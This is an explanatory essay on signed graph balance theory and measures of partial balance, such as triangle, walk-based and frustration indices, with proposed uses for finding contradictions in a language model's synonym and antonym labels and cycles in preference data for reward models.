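# Signed graph balance as a test for contradictions in the concept relations and preferences of AI systems

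## What signed graphs and balance are

A signed graph is a set of nodes joined by links, each marked positive or negative. The nodes can be people, countries, words or statements. A positive link means that two nodes are alike, allied or in agreement, and a negative link means that they are opposed. The graph is balanced when the signs never contradict each other around a closed loop. Psychologists and mathematicians developed this idea in the 1940s and 1950s to describe friendship and enmity, and others have since applied it much more widely. In their review *Structural balance in complex networks*, Vaccario, Górski and colleagues (2026) sort the signed networks that researchers have studied into social, economic, international, cognitive and biological ones. They have no separate class for AI systems, but a language model also learns which concepts go together and which clash, and developers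 train it on large collections of preferences. Measures of balance might expose contradictions in those concept relations or preferences.

Suppose a language model labels "fast" and "quick" as synonyms, "quick" and "rapid" as synonyms, and "fast" and "rapid" as antonyms. If synonyms mean the same thing and antonyms mean opposite things, the three labels cannot all be right. Now suppose the same model compares three draft replies to a customer, two at a time, and picks A over B, B over C, and C over A. No ranking of the drafts is consistent with all three choices. In both cases, each judgment looks fine by itself, and the contradiction appears only when all three are considered together. The two cases need different mathematics because choices have a direction, unlike synonym and antonym labels.

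### From Heider to Cartwright and Harary

The idea of balance comes from the psychology of attitudes. Heider (1946), in *Attitudes and Cognitive Organization*, looked at the relations among a person, another person and a thing. If Paul likes Olga and Olga made a certain film, Paul will tend to like the film. Heider called the three relations balanced if all are positive, or if two are negative and one is positive. In his theory, an unbalanced set of relations either changes or produces tension in the person's mind.

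Heider got the rule by treating liking as though it were identity. If a = b and b = c, then a = c. If a = b but b ≠ c, then a ≠ c. Identity also allows all three relations to be negative, since three things can all differ from one another, but Heider thought this case "too indetermined" to count as good psychological balance. His doubt about it later led to a second definition of balance.

*Structural Balance* (Cartwright and Harary, 1956) restated Heider's psychological theory in terms of graph theory. A cycle is a route along links that returns to its starting node without visiting any other node twice. Each positive link has the value +1 and each negative link −1, and the sign of a cycle is the product of these values. A cycle is therefore positive if it has an even number of negative links, including zero, and negative if it has an odd number. A signed graph is balanced if all its cycles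 are positive. For three nodes this definition matches Heider's rule, but it also applies to graphs of any size. A graph with no cycles is balanced because it has no cycle that could be negative.

Diaz-Diaz, Candellone and colleagues (2025) point out in *Signed Networks* that Heider's balance concerns how one individual sees a situation, whereas the later definition concerns the graph as a whole and leaves perception out. The later definition can therefore be applied to things that have no feelings about their own consistency. Cartwright and Harary suggested applying it to power systems, communication networks and "perhaps neural networks", and left it to future research whether any of these tends towards balance.

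Cartwright and Harary also distinguished disliking, which is the opposite of liking, from merely not liking. They gave an opposed pair a negative link and an unrelated pair no link. To show that this mattered, they reanalyzed an experiment by the psychologist Nehemiah Jordan, whose subjects rated how unpleasant they found 64 imagined situations. Jordan had counted "has no sort of bond" as a negative relation, and on that count balanced situations scored 46 for unpleasantness and unbalanced ones 57. When Cartwright and Harary treated the missing bonds as missing links instead, the situations that were still balanced averaged 39, those still unbalanced averaged 66, and those that no longer contained a cycle averaged 51. Jordan's coding had made the effect of balance look smaller. The same mistake is easy to make with words. "Banana" and "justice" have little to do with each other, but they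 are hardly opposites, and a negative link between them could add contradictions that aren't in the model's concept relations.

### Why a balanced graph has at most two camps

Harary proved in 1953 that a signed graph is balanced exactly when its nodes can be split into at most two groups, with every positive link inside a group and every negative link between the groups. Testing for balance therefore doesn't require checking every cycle, which would be impractical in a large graph because the number of cycles can grow exponentially with the graph's size.

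Colouring the nodes shows why. One starts by painting any node red and walks outward along the links, keeping the same colour across a positive link and switching between red and blue across a negative link. This fails only if two routes to the same node give it different colours. One route then has an even number of negative links and the other an odd number, so together they form a loop with an odd number of negative links. (If the routes meet along the way, the loop splits into smaller cycles, at least one of which has an odd number.) A balanced graph contains no such cycle, so the colouring never fails, and the red nodes and the blue nodes are the two camps. If the graph is disconnected, one colours each piece separately.

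Conversely, suppose the nodes split into two camps, with positive links within each camp and negative links between them. A cycle ends where it starts, so it crosses between the camps an even number of times. It therefore contains an even number of negative links, which makes it positive. Traag, Doreian and Mrvar (2018), in *Partitioning signed networks*, give essentially this proof in terms of the signs of paths.

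The colouring is also a practical test, because it needs one pass over the links and produces evidence whether it succeeds or fails. If it succeeds, it gives two camps that any reader can check link by link, which is why *Negative (and Positive) Circles in Signed Graphs* (2017) describes the split as a certificate of balance. If it fails, it identifies a specific cycle whose signs violate balance, which in a concept graph gives a short list of concepts to examine.

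There is a compact way to write the theorem, which Zaslavsky (2013), in *Matrices in the Theory of Signed Simple Graphs*, gives. The graph is balanced if and only if one can assign each node i a value x(i) of +1 or −1 so that

sign of the link between i and j = x(i) · x(j).

In a balanced graph, the signs of all the links follow from a single sign per node. A hundred concepts can have up to 4,950 links between them, but if the graph is balanced, a hundred plus or minus signs are enough to determine the sign of every link.

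Triangles are easy to count, and checking them is enough to test for balance when every pair of nodes has a link. In sparser graphs, checking only triangles can miss an imbalance. For example, a square of four nodes with three positive links and one negative link is unbalanced, but it contains no triangles.

### The four triangles and weak balance

With three nodes and three links, there are only four patterns of sign, if one ignores which node is which.

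| Signs of the three links | Product | Balanced | Weakly balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| + + + | + | yes | yes |
| + − − | + | yes | yes |
| + + − | − | no | no |
| − − − | − | no | yes |

The three nodes of a triangle can stand for yes-or-no questions, with a positive link meaning that two questions have the same answer and a negative link meaning that they have opposite answers. Three positive links are possible if all three questions have the same answer. One positive and two negative links are possible if the two positively linked questions share an answer and the third has the opposite one. Two positive links and one negative are impossible, because the positive links require all three answers to be the same, while the negative link requires two of them to differ. Three negative links are also impossible, because with only two possible answers, at least two of the three questions must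 have the same one.

The last of these arguments works only if there are exactly two answers. Three countries can all be at war with one another, and the labels "red", "green" and "blue" all exclude one another, so an all-negative triangle is not strange in either case. In 1967 James Davis proposed a looser standard, which according to *Six signed Petersen graphs, and their automorphisms* (2013) was meant as a possibly more realistic ideal for social groups. A signed graph is weakly balanced if no cycle has exactly one negative link. Every balanced graph is weakly balanced, because each of its cycles has an even number of negative links, and many unbalanced graphs are weakly balanced too.

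In the version of the theorem for weak balance, a graph is weakly balanced exactly when its nodes split into any number of groups, with positive links inside the groups and negative links between them. Traag and colleagues prove this by placing two nodes in the same group whenever a chain of positive links connects them. A negative link inside a group would then close a cycle with no other negative link, which weak balance forbids. Conversely, if such groups exist, a cycle that leaves its group must contain at least two negative links, one on the way out and one on the way back. Weak balance therefore follows the logic of "equal" and "not equal" that Heider began with, including the case he set aside.

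Which standard to apply to a model's concepts depends on what the negative links mean. If a negative link means "is the opposite of" or "has the other truth value", balance is the right test. If it only means "is different from" or "excludes", an all-negative triangle is not a fault, and a strict balance test will wrongly report a contradiction whenever a model correctly treats three categories as mutually exclusive.

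The meaning of the positive links matters just as much. Most people would agree that "warm" is like "lukewarm", that "lukewarm" is like "cool", and that "warm" and "cool" are opposed. This triangle has exactly one negative link, so it fails both tests even though nobody has made a mistake. Likeness comes in degrees and fades over a few steps, but in the theorems it carries over intact. An unbalanced cycle is therefore a real contradiction only to the extent that a positive link means something close to "the same".

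### Switching

Switching a node means flipping the sign of every link at that node. This leaves the sign of every cycle unchanged, because a cycle contains either none or exactly two of the node's links, and flipping two signs doesn't change their product. Switching any number of nodes therefore doesn't change whether the graph is balanced.

For statements, switching means replacing a statement with its negation. If "the door is open" becomes "the door is not open", everything that agreed with the statement now disagrees with it, and vice versa. This rewording neither creates nor removes a contradiction, so it should not change the result of any test for contradictions among yes-or-no statements, and it does not change whether a signed graph is balanced.

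Counting negative links is therefore a poor way to look for contradictions. Switching one node of an all-positive triangle turns two links negative and gives the other kind of balanced triangle. Switching one node of an all-negative triangle leaves a single negative link and gives the other kind of unbalanced triangle. A graph is balanced if and only if some series of switches makes every link positive. In a balanced graph, switching all the nodes in one camp does this. Zaslavsky credits the psychologists Robert Abelson and Milton Rosenberg with first using switching on signed graphs.

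Switching does not always preserve weak balance. Traag and colleagues note that the all-negative triangle is weakly balanced but stops being so after one switch. Switching relies on negation, which makes sense when there are two possible answers. With three or more categories, "not red" does not pick out any one of the others.

### Comparisons, rankings and reward models

Preferences enter AI development mostly as pairwise comparisons, which are judgments that one of two items is better, such as response A over response B to the same prompt. A comparison has a direction, since "A beats B" and "B beats A" are different judgments. Cartwright and Harary extended balance to links with arrows on them, but a loop in their extension can include arrows pointing either way.

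Comparisons are transitive if, whenever A beats B and B beats C, A also beats C. A preference cycle is a loop of three or more items that violates this rule, such as when A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. If every pair has been compared and there are no ties, the items can be ranked if and only if there are no cycles. Three items have eight possible sets of results, of which six are rankings and two are cycles, so tossing a coin for each pair would produce a cycle a quarter of the time.

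But cycles can arise without carelessness. For example, three voters might rank three responses in the orders A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Each voter is consistent, but two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so the majority preferences form a cycle. The same can happen with a single judge who compares responses on accuracy, brevity and tone and prefers whichever wins on two of the three.

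A reward model is a model trained on comparisons to give each response a score, which then guides the training of another model. Developers collect pairs of responses to the same prompt and ask people which response in each pair is better. Sometimes they ask a language model judge instead, that is, a language model told to say which of two responses is better. The usual way of getting from these choices to scores is the Bradley–Terry model, named after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. If A has score s(A) and B has score s(B), the model sets

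probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^(s(B) − s(A))).

Equivalently, the log odds of preferring A to B equal s(A) − s(B). If the scores are equal, each option has a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring option's chance to about 73%, and a lead of two points raises it to about 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people made as probable as possible.

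The formula resembles Zaslavsky's way of writing balance. There, the sign of a link is the product of two node values; here, the log odds of a comparison are the difference between two node values. And differences have to cancel around a loop:

(s(A) − s(B)) + (s(B) − s(C)) + (s(C) − s(A)) = 0.

Suppose that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time. Each comparison has log odds of about 0.85, so the total around the loop is about 2.54, and no choice of scores can produce it. With equally many votes on each pair, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry model gives all three responses the same score and predicts a 50% chance of winning in every comparison, so the scores don't reflect people's fairly clear preferences about each pair.

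### Three kinds of contradiction

The word "contradiction" can refer to several different faults here, and a test for one of them may miss the others completely.

Sometimes the relations cannot all be true. Suppose a model's outputs imply that "the valve is open" and "the light is green" always have the same truth value, that "the light is green" and "the pump is running" do too, and that "the valve is open" and "the pump is running" always have opposite ones. Whatever the state of the machine, at least one of these relations is false. These relations form an unbalanced signed graph, and one can find the contradiction without asking the model whether the valve is open.

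An AI model may also give answers that violate its relations even when those relations are consistent with each other. Suppose the three statements about the machine should all get the same answer, so that every link is positive and the graph is balanced. If the model is asked about each statement separately and answers yes for the valve, yes for the light and no for the pump, it violates two of its own relations. No measure of balance can detect this, because the graph contains the relations but not the answers. The Ising model of magnetism is a close analogue. Each atom points up or down, and its links to its neighbours favour either the same direction or opposite ones. Vaccario and colleagues observe that when those links conflict around a cycle, turning the atoms cannot remove the conflict. Atoms can also point the wrong way when the links do not conflict, and then turning them fixes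 the problem completely. Likewise, changing an AI model's answers can remove every violation only if its relations can all be satisfied together.

Finally, some sets of comparisons fit no ranking, as when a language model judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. The colouring test cannot detect this cycle because there are no camps to find. Detecting it requires following the direction of each preference. A reward model that gives each response a single score cannot produce such a cycle, because scores can always be put in order. But the votes used to train it may contain many such cycles.

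## Measuring how far a signed graph is from balance

The colouring test shows only whether a signed graph is balanced, and almost all signed graphs built from real data fail it. A graph with ten thousand labels can fail because one label is wrong or because five thousand are. Distinguishing these cases requires a measure of partial balance. Researchers have proposed many such measures, usually scaled so that a balanced graph scores 1. These measures are based on different quantities and sometimes rank the same graphs in opposite orders.

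### Counting triangles

The simplest measure is the triangle index, the share of triangles that are balanced. One computes it from the signed adjacency matrix, A, whose entry in row i and column j is +1 if nodes i and j have a positive link, −1 if they have a negative link and 0 if they have none. The matrix |A| is A without the minus signs.

The i-th diagonal entry of A³ equals the number of positive three-link routes from node i back to itself, minus the number of negative ones. Any such route goes round a triangle. Adding up the diagonal entries gives the trace, written tr, which includes each triangle six times, because a route can start at any of the three corners and run in either direction. So tr(A³) is six times the number of balanced triangles minus unbalanced ones, tr(|A|³) is six times the number of all triangles, and

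triangle index = ½ · (1 + tr(A³) / tr(|A|³)).

Using the i-th diagonal entries instead of the traces gives the share of balanced triangles at node i. In a concept graph, this shows which words take part in the most contradictions.

The index has no adjustable number, but it still involves choices. One is whether to use weak balance, which counts the all-negative triangle as balanced. Another is what value to give a graph with no triangles. Aref and Wilson (2015) use 1 in *Measuring Partial Balance in Signed Networks*. An unbalanced square then gets a perfect score, because the index ignores every link outside a triangle, which can be most of the links in a sparse graph.

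### Longer cycles and closed walks

Cartwright and Harary originally proposed measuring balance as the share of all cycles, of any length, that are balanced. Long cycles dominate this measure because they vastly outnumber short ones. In a random graph that Aref and Wilson examined, cycles of ten or more links made up over 96% of all cycles, and the measure settled near 0.5 once more than five links were negative.

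They also showed why. If each link is negative with probability q, independently of the others, the expected share of balanced cycles among those with k links is

½ · (1 + (1 − 2q)^k).

If a fifth of the links are negative and they are placed at random, the chance that a cycle is balanced is 61% for triangles but 50.3% for cycles of ten links. Long cycles are balanced about half the time even when the graph has only a moderate number of negative links, so a measure dominated by them gives different graphs nearly the same score.

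Counting all the cycles in a large graph is also impractical. The usual way round both problems is to count closed walks, which return to their starting node but may repeat nodes and links, and to give long walks less weight. Powers of A do the counting, as they did for triangles. If one divides the count for length k by k! (1 × 2 × … × k) and adds up all lengths, the sum is the matrix exponential, exp(A). The walk-based index is then

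K = tr exp(A) / tr exp(|A|).

K is 1 for a balanced graph, because a series of switches can make every link positive without changing the sign of any closed walk. K is lower for any other graph. Computing K requires only the eigenvalues of A and |A|, so it can be computed for graphs with hundreds of thousands of links. Dividing the i-th diagonal entry of exp(A) by that of exp(|A|) gives a version of K for node i.

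The weight 1/k! is not derived from any theory of contradiction. Vaccario and colleagues list several alternatives, including β^k, where the analyst chooses β to set how much longer walks count. Closed walks also include those that go along a link and straight back. Such a walk uses the same sign twice, so it is always positive, even though it provides no evidence about consistency.

### The fewest links to flip

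The frustration index, written L, takes a different approach. One colours every node red or blue, in any way at all, and counts the links that the colouring violates: positive links between different colours and negative links within one colour. The frustration index is the lowest count that any colouring achieves. If x(i) is +1 for a red node and −1 for a blue one, and a(i, j) is the sign of a link, then

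L = minimum over all colourings of ½ · Σ (1 − a(i, j) · x(i) · x(j)),

where the sum runs over the links. Each satisfied link adds 0 to it and each violated link adds 1. Flipping the violated links makes the graph balanced, and so does deleting them, so L is also the smallest number of flips or deletions that will do the job. Physicists know the same minimisation as the search for the lowest-energy state of an Ising magnet, and one can apply it to the signed weights of a neural network too.

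*On the maximum and negative frustration indices of graphs* (2026) defines L in another equivalent way, as the smallest number of negative links that any series of switches can leave. The definitions agree because, if we switch every blue node, the links that are then negative are exactly those that the colouring violated. For yes-or-no statements, L is therefore the smallest number of disagreements we can reach by replacing statements with their negations.

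To compare graphs of different sizes, Aref and Wilson use

F = 1 − 2L/m,

where m is the number of links. The 2 is there because L is never more than m/2. A random colouring violates each link with probability one half, so it violates m/2 links on average, and at least one colouring must do no worse than the average. Many graphs cannot get close to this limit, so F seldom comes near 0. A single unbalanced triangle has L = 1 and F = 1/3, even though it is as unbalanced as a triangle can be.

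The frustration index also depends on choices about how to weight violations and how many groups to allow. It gives equal weight to negative links inside a group and positive links between groups, whereas a parametric version in Vaccario and colleagues' review gives them weights α and 1 − α respectively. The index allows only two groups, and allowing any number makes it a measure of distance from weak balance. Computer scientists call the problem of computing that distance correlation clustering.

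The index also helps to locate contradictions, because the best colouring comes with a list of the links it violates. Every unbalanced cycle contains an odd number of these links, so flipping all of them removes every contradiction. But several lists may be equally short. In a single unbalanced triangle, flipping any one of the three links restores balance, so you can't tell from the graph which label was wrong.

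### Six triangles with one link in common

Suppose a language model labels "big" and "large" as antonyms, and each of them as a synonym of the same six other words, such as "huge" and "vast". The graph has one negative link and twelve positive ones. It contains six triangles, each made of "big", "large" and one of the other words, and all six are unbalanced, so the triangle index is 0. But changing the sign of the link between "big" and "large" would balance the whole graph, so the frustration index is only 1, and the normalised value is 1 − 2/13 = 11/13, or about 0.85.

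Vaccario and colleagues use this arrangement to show how much local and global measures can differ, and contrast it with triangles that share no links. For six separate triangles, each with one negative link, the measures are as follows.

| | Six triangles sharing the negative link | Six separate triangles |
|---|---|---|
| Links | 13 | 18 |
| Triangle index | 0 | 0 |
| Walk-based index K | 0.46 | 0.69 |
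| Frustration index L | 1 | 6 |
| Normalised frustration F | 0.85 | 0.33 |

The triangle index is the same for one mistake and for six. The other two measures distinguish the graphs but rank them in opposite order of closeness to balance. K is higher for the separate triangles largely because walks of length zero or two, which cannot be negative, make up 74% of the weighted total in that graph and only 35% in the graph with the shared link.

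The frustration index is the better guide to how many labels to correct. The triangle index gives a reasonable indication of how often a user will run into a contradiction, since every one of the six words leads to one. The node-level version of K also helps with the repair by showing where the bad link is. It is about 0.36 for "big" and "large", the two ends of that link, and 0.58 for each of the other words.

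### Testing is easy, measuring is hard

The colouring test needs only one pass over the links, because the colour of one node determines the colours of its neighbours. In a graph with contradictions, satisfying some links means violating others, so one node's colour no longer determines the rest. A connected graph of 100 nodes has about 6 × 10^29 different colourings to compare.

Finding the frustration index is NP-hard, which means that a method guaranteed to solve every case in a reasonable (polynomial) time would also solve a huge family of other problems that seem to have no such method. The proof goes through a classic problem called maximum cut, which asks for a division of a graph's nodes into two groups with as many links as possible running between them. Make every link negative. A colouring then violates exactly those links whose ends have the same colour, so

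L = number of links − size of the maximum cut.

For example, if four nodes all have negative links to one another, the best division is two against two. It cuts four of the six links, so L is 2, the number of links left uncut. Any fast general method for computing the frustration index would therefore also solve maximum cut quickly.

Approximating the frustration index is also hard. Aref, Mason and Wilson (2016), in *A modelling and computational study of the frustration index in signed networks*, note that guaranteeing an answer within a constant factor of the true one is NP-hard if the Unique Games Conjecture, a standard assumption in complexity theory, is true. A polynomial-time method does exist for graphs that can be drawn without crossing links. Another algorithm takes time proportional to 2^L · m², where L is the frustration index and m is the number of links, so it is practical if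 L is 10 but impractical if L is in the hundreds.

But NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and real graphs are often much easier. Aref and colleagues restate the problem as a binary program, a form that commercial optimisation software handles well. Each node gets a variable x that is 0 or 1 for its colour, and each link gets a variable f that must be 1 if the colouring violates it. For a positive link between i and j, the constraints are

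f ≥ x(i) − x(j) and f ≥ x(j) − x(i),

so f can be 0 only if the colours match. For a negative link they are

f ≥ x(i) + x(j) − 1 and f ≥ 1 − x(i) − x(j),

so f can be 0 only if the colours differ. The solver minimises the sum of all the f's.

It does so by branch and bound, which fixes colours one by one and abandons a branch as soon as a lower bound shows it cannot beat the best colouring found so far. The bound comes from letting the variables take fractional values. At first this bound is useless, because setting every x to ½ satisfies all the constraints and gives a bound of 0. Aref and colleagues improve it by fixing the colour of the best-connected node, branching on well-connected nodes first, and adding a rule that the three f's of any unbalanced triangle must total at least 1. On 100 random graphs of 40 to 50 nodes, these changes cut one model's average solve time from 41.6 seconds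 to 4.1.

Comparison with the exact values revealed errors in earlier work. For a cell-signalling network with 779 links, one team had published a frustration index of 210, and another had put it between 196 and 219. The true value is 193, computed using the new models in less than a second. In 51 networks of alliances and conflicts between countries, every value from an earlier search was too high. Incomplete searches typically overestimate the inconsistency because they stop at a colouring that isn't the best one.

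In ten hours, an ordinary desktop computer could compute the frustration index of real networks with up to about 30,000 links, but of random ones with only up to about 2,000. Aref and Wilson (2017), in *Balance and Frustration in Signed Networks*, used a machine with 32 processors to handle larger networks. The largest, a network of votes in Wikipedia elections, had 99,917 links and a frustration index of 14,532, and took 9.3 hours. In some of Aref and colleagues' tests on random graphs, 30% to 90% of the solver's time went on proving that no better colouring exists. Stopping early therefore often gives the right index, along with a range guaranteed to contain it.

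Beyond that size, heuristics that improve a colouring step by step have produced estimates for networks of up to about 700,000 links, but without proof that the estimates are close to the true values. *Scalable Algorithm for Finding Balanced Subgraphs with Tolerance in Signed Networks* (2024) instead searches for a large part of the graph that is balanced or nearly so. *Characterizing Attitudinal Network Graphs through Frustration Cloud* (2020) uses many balanced versions of a graph, which need not include the closest one.

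Spectral methods replace the two colours with arbitrary real numbers, which makes the minimisation easy. Let D be the diagonal matrix that holds each node's number of links. For a colouring x, the quantity xᵀ(D − A)x equals four times the number of violated links. The smallest eigenvalue λ of D − A is the minimum of that quantity, divided by xᵀx, over all real vectors, and the colourings are only a few of those. With n nodes, it follows that

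L ≥ nλ/4.

In a connected graph, λ is 0 exactly when the graph is balanced. In unbalanced graphs, how close the bound comes to the true index varies a lot. Calculated from the eigenvalues that Aref and Wilson report, the bound is 223 for a network of 100 US senators whose true index is 331, but only about 20 for a bacterial gene network whose true index is 371. In a graph made of several unconnected pieces, λ reflects only the most balanced piece, so it is 0 if one piece is balanced, even when all the others contain contradictions.

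Scali and Kyriienko (2026), in *Learning structural balance of graphs from quantum spectral features*, train a model to predict the frustration index instead of searching for it. The model's inputs are five numbers that summarise how the number of violated links is distributed over all colourings. On graphs of 12 nodes, the average error was just under 0.4 flips, about half the error of predictions from counts of links and triangles. They designed the method for quantum computers, but an ordinary computer can sample the distribution by drawing random colourings. An exact solver needs only milliseconds for graphs this small, so the method would be most useful on much larger graphs, where its predictions are harder to check.

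Fast methods can also find camps that aren't there. *Mesoscale structures in signed networks* (Zhang, Boichak and colleagues, 2025) compared five ways of dividing networks into groups. The Louvain method, which favours positive links inside groups and negative links between them, took less than 0.2 seconds on each of three test networks, the largest with about 51,000 links. In all four gene networks in the paper's collection, it found mostly balanced relations between groups, while statistical block models, which do not assume balance, found mostly unbalanced ones. Every signed graph has a best two-colouring, even a random graph, so finding one is no evidence that a model's concepts form two camps.

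### Which measure to trust

Aref and Wilson's comparison of measures sets out four axioms: a measure should (1) lie between 0 and 1, (2) equal 1 exactly when the graph is balanced, (3) give two unconnected graphs taken together a score between their separate scores, and (4) stay the same under switching. The triangle index fails the second axiom because of cases like the square. The walk-based index (rescaled to run from 0 to 1) and normalised frustration satisfy all four.

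Aref and Wilson then look at four further properties. Normalised frustration has three of them and the walk-based index has one. For instance, deleting a link that belongs to a smallest set of repairs should never lower the score. Normalised frustration lacks the property that adding a separate unbalanced triangle should always lower the score. Such a triangle has F = 1/3 by itself, so adding it raises the score of any graph that is below 1/3. This part of the comparison slightly favours normalised frustration, because two of the four properties refer to the links that the frustration index picks out. Aref and Wilson acknowledge the risk of bias and decline to call these properties axioms.

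Aref and Wilson's results on real networks make a stronger case for normalised frustration. A yeast gene network with 1,080 links has a triangle index of 0.54, close to the 0.5 expected if each sign were set by a coin toss. Its normalised frustration is 0.92, because flipping the signs of 41 links is enough to balance it. When they shuffled the signs at random among the links, balancing the network took 124 flips on average, but the triangle index hardly changed, because the network has only 70 triangles and most of its links lie outside them. They recommend normalised frustration wherever the graph is small enough to compute it.

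Vaccario and colleagues reply in their review that a global optimum may be irrelevant to the system. Heider's theory concerns tension that a person feels, and nobody perceives a cycle of six acquaintances. People who adjust their friendships one at a time may never reach the nearest balanced arrangement, even if it is only a few changes away. On this view, short cycles are the right unit when agents set their links according to what they can see. This reason for stopping at triangles does not apply when the links record some process outside the nodes.

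A concept graph drawn from a language model seems to belong to the second group. Its nodes are words, which do not choose their links, and a contradiction in a cycle of six words counts as much as one in a cycle of three. This favours the frustration index. But similarity in meaning fades along a chain of near-synonyms, which is a reason to trust short cycles more. Vaccario and colleagues also cite a finding by Singh and Adhikari that short cycles predict the signs of links better than long ones. A sensible analysis of a concept graph would give both numbers and examine the links behind them. Judging whether either number is surprising also requires a null model, a randomised version of the data for comparison.

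All of these measures can detect labels that contradict one another, but not a mistake that a model makes consistently. If a model treats a word as meaning its exact opposite and labels every link accordingly, it has switched that node, and any measure that satisfies the fourth axiom will keep the same value.

### Weighted links and uncertain signs

A language model can usually assign a probability to each plus or minus label. It will assign a higher probability to "hot" and "cold" being opposites than to "brave" and "careful" being opposites, and reducing both pairs to a minus sign discards that difference.

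For the triangle and walk-based measures, one can simply put weights into A in place of +1 and −1. For the frustration index, Aref and colleagues let each link have a weight w between −1 and 1 and define its violation as

f = (1 − w)/2 if the two nodes have the same colour, and (1 + w)/2 if they differ.

They report, from preliminary tests, that this version is even faster to solve than the original.

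If p is the probability that a link is positive and the link's weight is w = 2p − 1, the formula gives a violation of 1 − p when the two nodes have the same colour and p when they have different colours. This is the probability that the colouring violates the link, so minimising the total finds the colouring with the fewest expected violations.

The minimum expected number of violations reflects both uncertainty about the labels and contradictions among them. Suppose a graph has 1,000 links, the model gives the most likely label for each link a probability of 90%, and those labels are perfectly balanced. The minimum is still 100 expected violations. Subtracting the smaller of p and 1 − p for every link isolates the contradictions. The result is a frustration index for the most likely signs in which each violated link adds |w|, so confident labels count for more and a label at 50% counts for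 nothing.

If label errors are independent, Aref and Wilson's formula for random signs extends to links with different probabilities, and the chance that a cycle is balanced is ½ · (1 + the product of its links' weights). For three labels that would form a balanced triangle, each 90% certain, that chance is ½ · (1 + 0.8³), or about 76%. So if a tenth of a model's labels are wrong at random, nearly a quarter of the triangles will be unbalanced even though the true relations contain no contradiction. The errors may not be independent, since a model that misunderstands a word is likely to mislabel several of that word's links.

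Vaccario and colleagues describe work by Gallo and colleagues showing that treating noisy signs as exact also makes a network appear to have more mutually hostile groups than it really has. Analysts may then mistake measurement error for a reason to adopt weak balance.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Balance Rate of Uncertain Signed Graphs*, study graphs in which the sign of each link is known but the link exists only with some probability. The balance rate is the probability that the links that do exist form a balanced graph. Computing it exactly is NP-hard, and the proof uses the frustration index, L. If every link is almost certain to exist, each missing link makes an outcome far less likely, so the balance rate depends almost entirely on L, the smallest number of links that must be missing for the graph to be balanced.

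The balance rate can be estimated with a sampling algorithm that goes through the links one at a time. When a link would join two separate pieces of the graph, the algorithm draws at random whether the link exists. When a link would close a cycle, the algorithm compares the link's sign with that of the path that already connects its ends, without drawing. If the signs agree, the graph stays balanced whether or not the link exists. If they disagree, the graph stays balanced only if the link is absent, so the algorithm multiplies its running estimate by the probability of absence. The average over many runs is the estimate of the balance rate. Compared with drawing every link at random, this method reduced the variance of the estimate by a factor of about 4 to 240, depending on the network. On a network of 2 million links, 200 samples took 1.6 seconds.

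Real signed networks rarely come with probabilities, so Wang and colleagues made up the existence probabilities in these tests. They also took large balanced parts of real networks, added five conflicting links mixed with 95 harmless ones, and used the balance rate to search for the five conflicting ones. A similar search would be useful for a concept graph in which a few bad labels cause most of the contradictions.

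Their model does not quite fit labels from a language model, because the uncertainty in those labels is usually about the sign. One could instead draw many sets of signs from the language model's probabilities and look at the spread of the frustration index across them. This would be more informative than counting how often the whole graph is balanced, because a large graph almost never would be. If a graph has 100 separate triangles, each with a 76% chance of being balanced, the chance that all of them are balanced is about one in a trillion.

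## Epinions, Slashdot and other social networks

Researchers have tested balance on social networks for longer than on any other kind of data. Psychologists began testing Heider's idea systematically in the 1960s, and since about 2010 researchers have applied it to websites with hundreds of thousands of signed links. The same network has repeatedly looked strongly balanced, weakly balanced or neither, depending on what researchers compared it with and how they counted. Anyone who measures balance in a language model's concept graph will have to make the same choices.

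### Trust, friends and votes

*Signed Networks in Social Media* (Leskovec, Huttenlocher and Kleinberg, 2010) studies three websites whose users openly approve or disapprove of one another. On Epinions, a product review site, users mark other reviewers as trusted or distrusted. On Slashdot, a technology news site, they tag each other as friends or foes. On Wikipedia, they vote for or against candidates for administrator, and each vote counts as a link from the voter to the candidate. The Epinions network has about 841,000 links, Slashdot's has 549,000 and Wikipedia's has 104,000. In each network, between 77% and 85% of the links are positive.

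If one ignores the direction of the links, 94% of the triangles on Epinions are balanced, and 91% on each of the other two sites. *A Survey of Signed Network Mining in Social Media* (2015) cites these shares as evidence that such networks are highly balanced. But a rival theory, status theory, does just as well by this standard. It holds that people send positive links to those they look up to and negative links to those they look down on. *Negative Link Prediction in Social Media* (2014) found that 92% of triangles on Epinions and 93% on Slashdot satisfy balance, while 95% and 93% satisfy status theory. We can't determine from such high raw shares which theory is right, or whether either is.

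### The share expected by chance

Aref and Wilson's formula for random cycles gives the share of triangles that would be balanced by chance. If each link is positive with probability p, independently of the others, one adds p³, the chance of three positive links, to 3p(1 − p)², the chance of exactly one, and the sum simplifies to

expected share of balanced triangles = ½ · (1 + (2p − 1)³).

If 80% of links are positive and the signs are assigned at random, 61% of triangles will be balanced on average. If 95% are positive, 86% will be.

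A measured share of balanced triangles therefore means little without a null model. The simplest one, sign shuffling, keeps every link in place and randomly reassigns the existing plus and minus signs. Szell and colleagues applied it in 2010 to Pardus, an online game whose players form friendships and alliances and declare enemies. They compared the real network with 1,000 shuffled versions, and according to Vaccario and colleagues, balanced triangles were more common than expected by chance and unbalanced ones rarer. Pardus is a useful case because its players have so many enemies. Only 55% of links are positive in the version of the network that Hao, Platnick and Kovács (2024) analyse in *Social balance in directed networks*, so chance alone would balance only about half the triangles.

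Leskovec and colleagues made the same comparison for their three sites. The table gives the share of each kind of triangle and, in brackets, the share expected after shuffling.

| Signs of the three links | Epinions | Slashdot | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| + + + | 87.0% (62.1%) | 84.0% (46.4%) | 70.2% (48.9%) |
| + − − | 7.1% (5.5%) | 7.2% (11.9%) | 20.7% (10.6%) |
| + + − | 5.2% (32.1%) | 7.7% (40.6%) | 8.0% (39.5%) |
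| − − − | 0.7% (0.3%) | 1.1% (1.2%) | 1.1% (1.0%) |
| All balanced | 94.1% (67.6%) | 91.2% (58.3%) | 90.9% (59.5%) |

On every site, triangles with exactly one negative link are far rarer than expected by chance. All-negative triangles are more common than expected on two of the sites and only slightly rarer on the third. Leskovec and colleagues concluded that the data fit weak balance better than Heider's original version of balance theory, because weak balance rules out only triangles with exactly one negative link.

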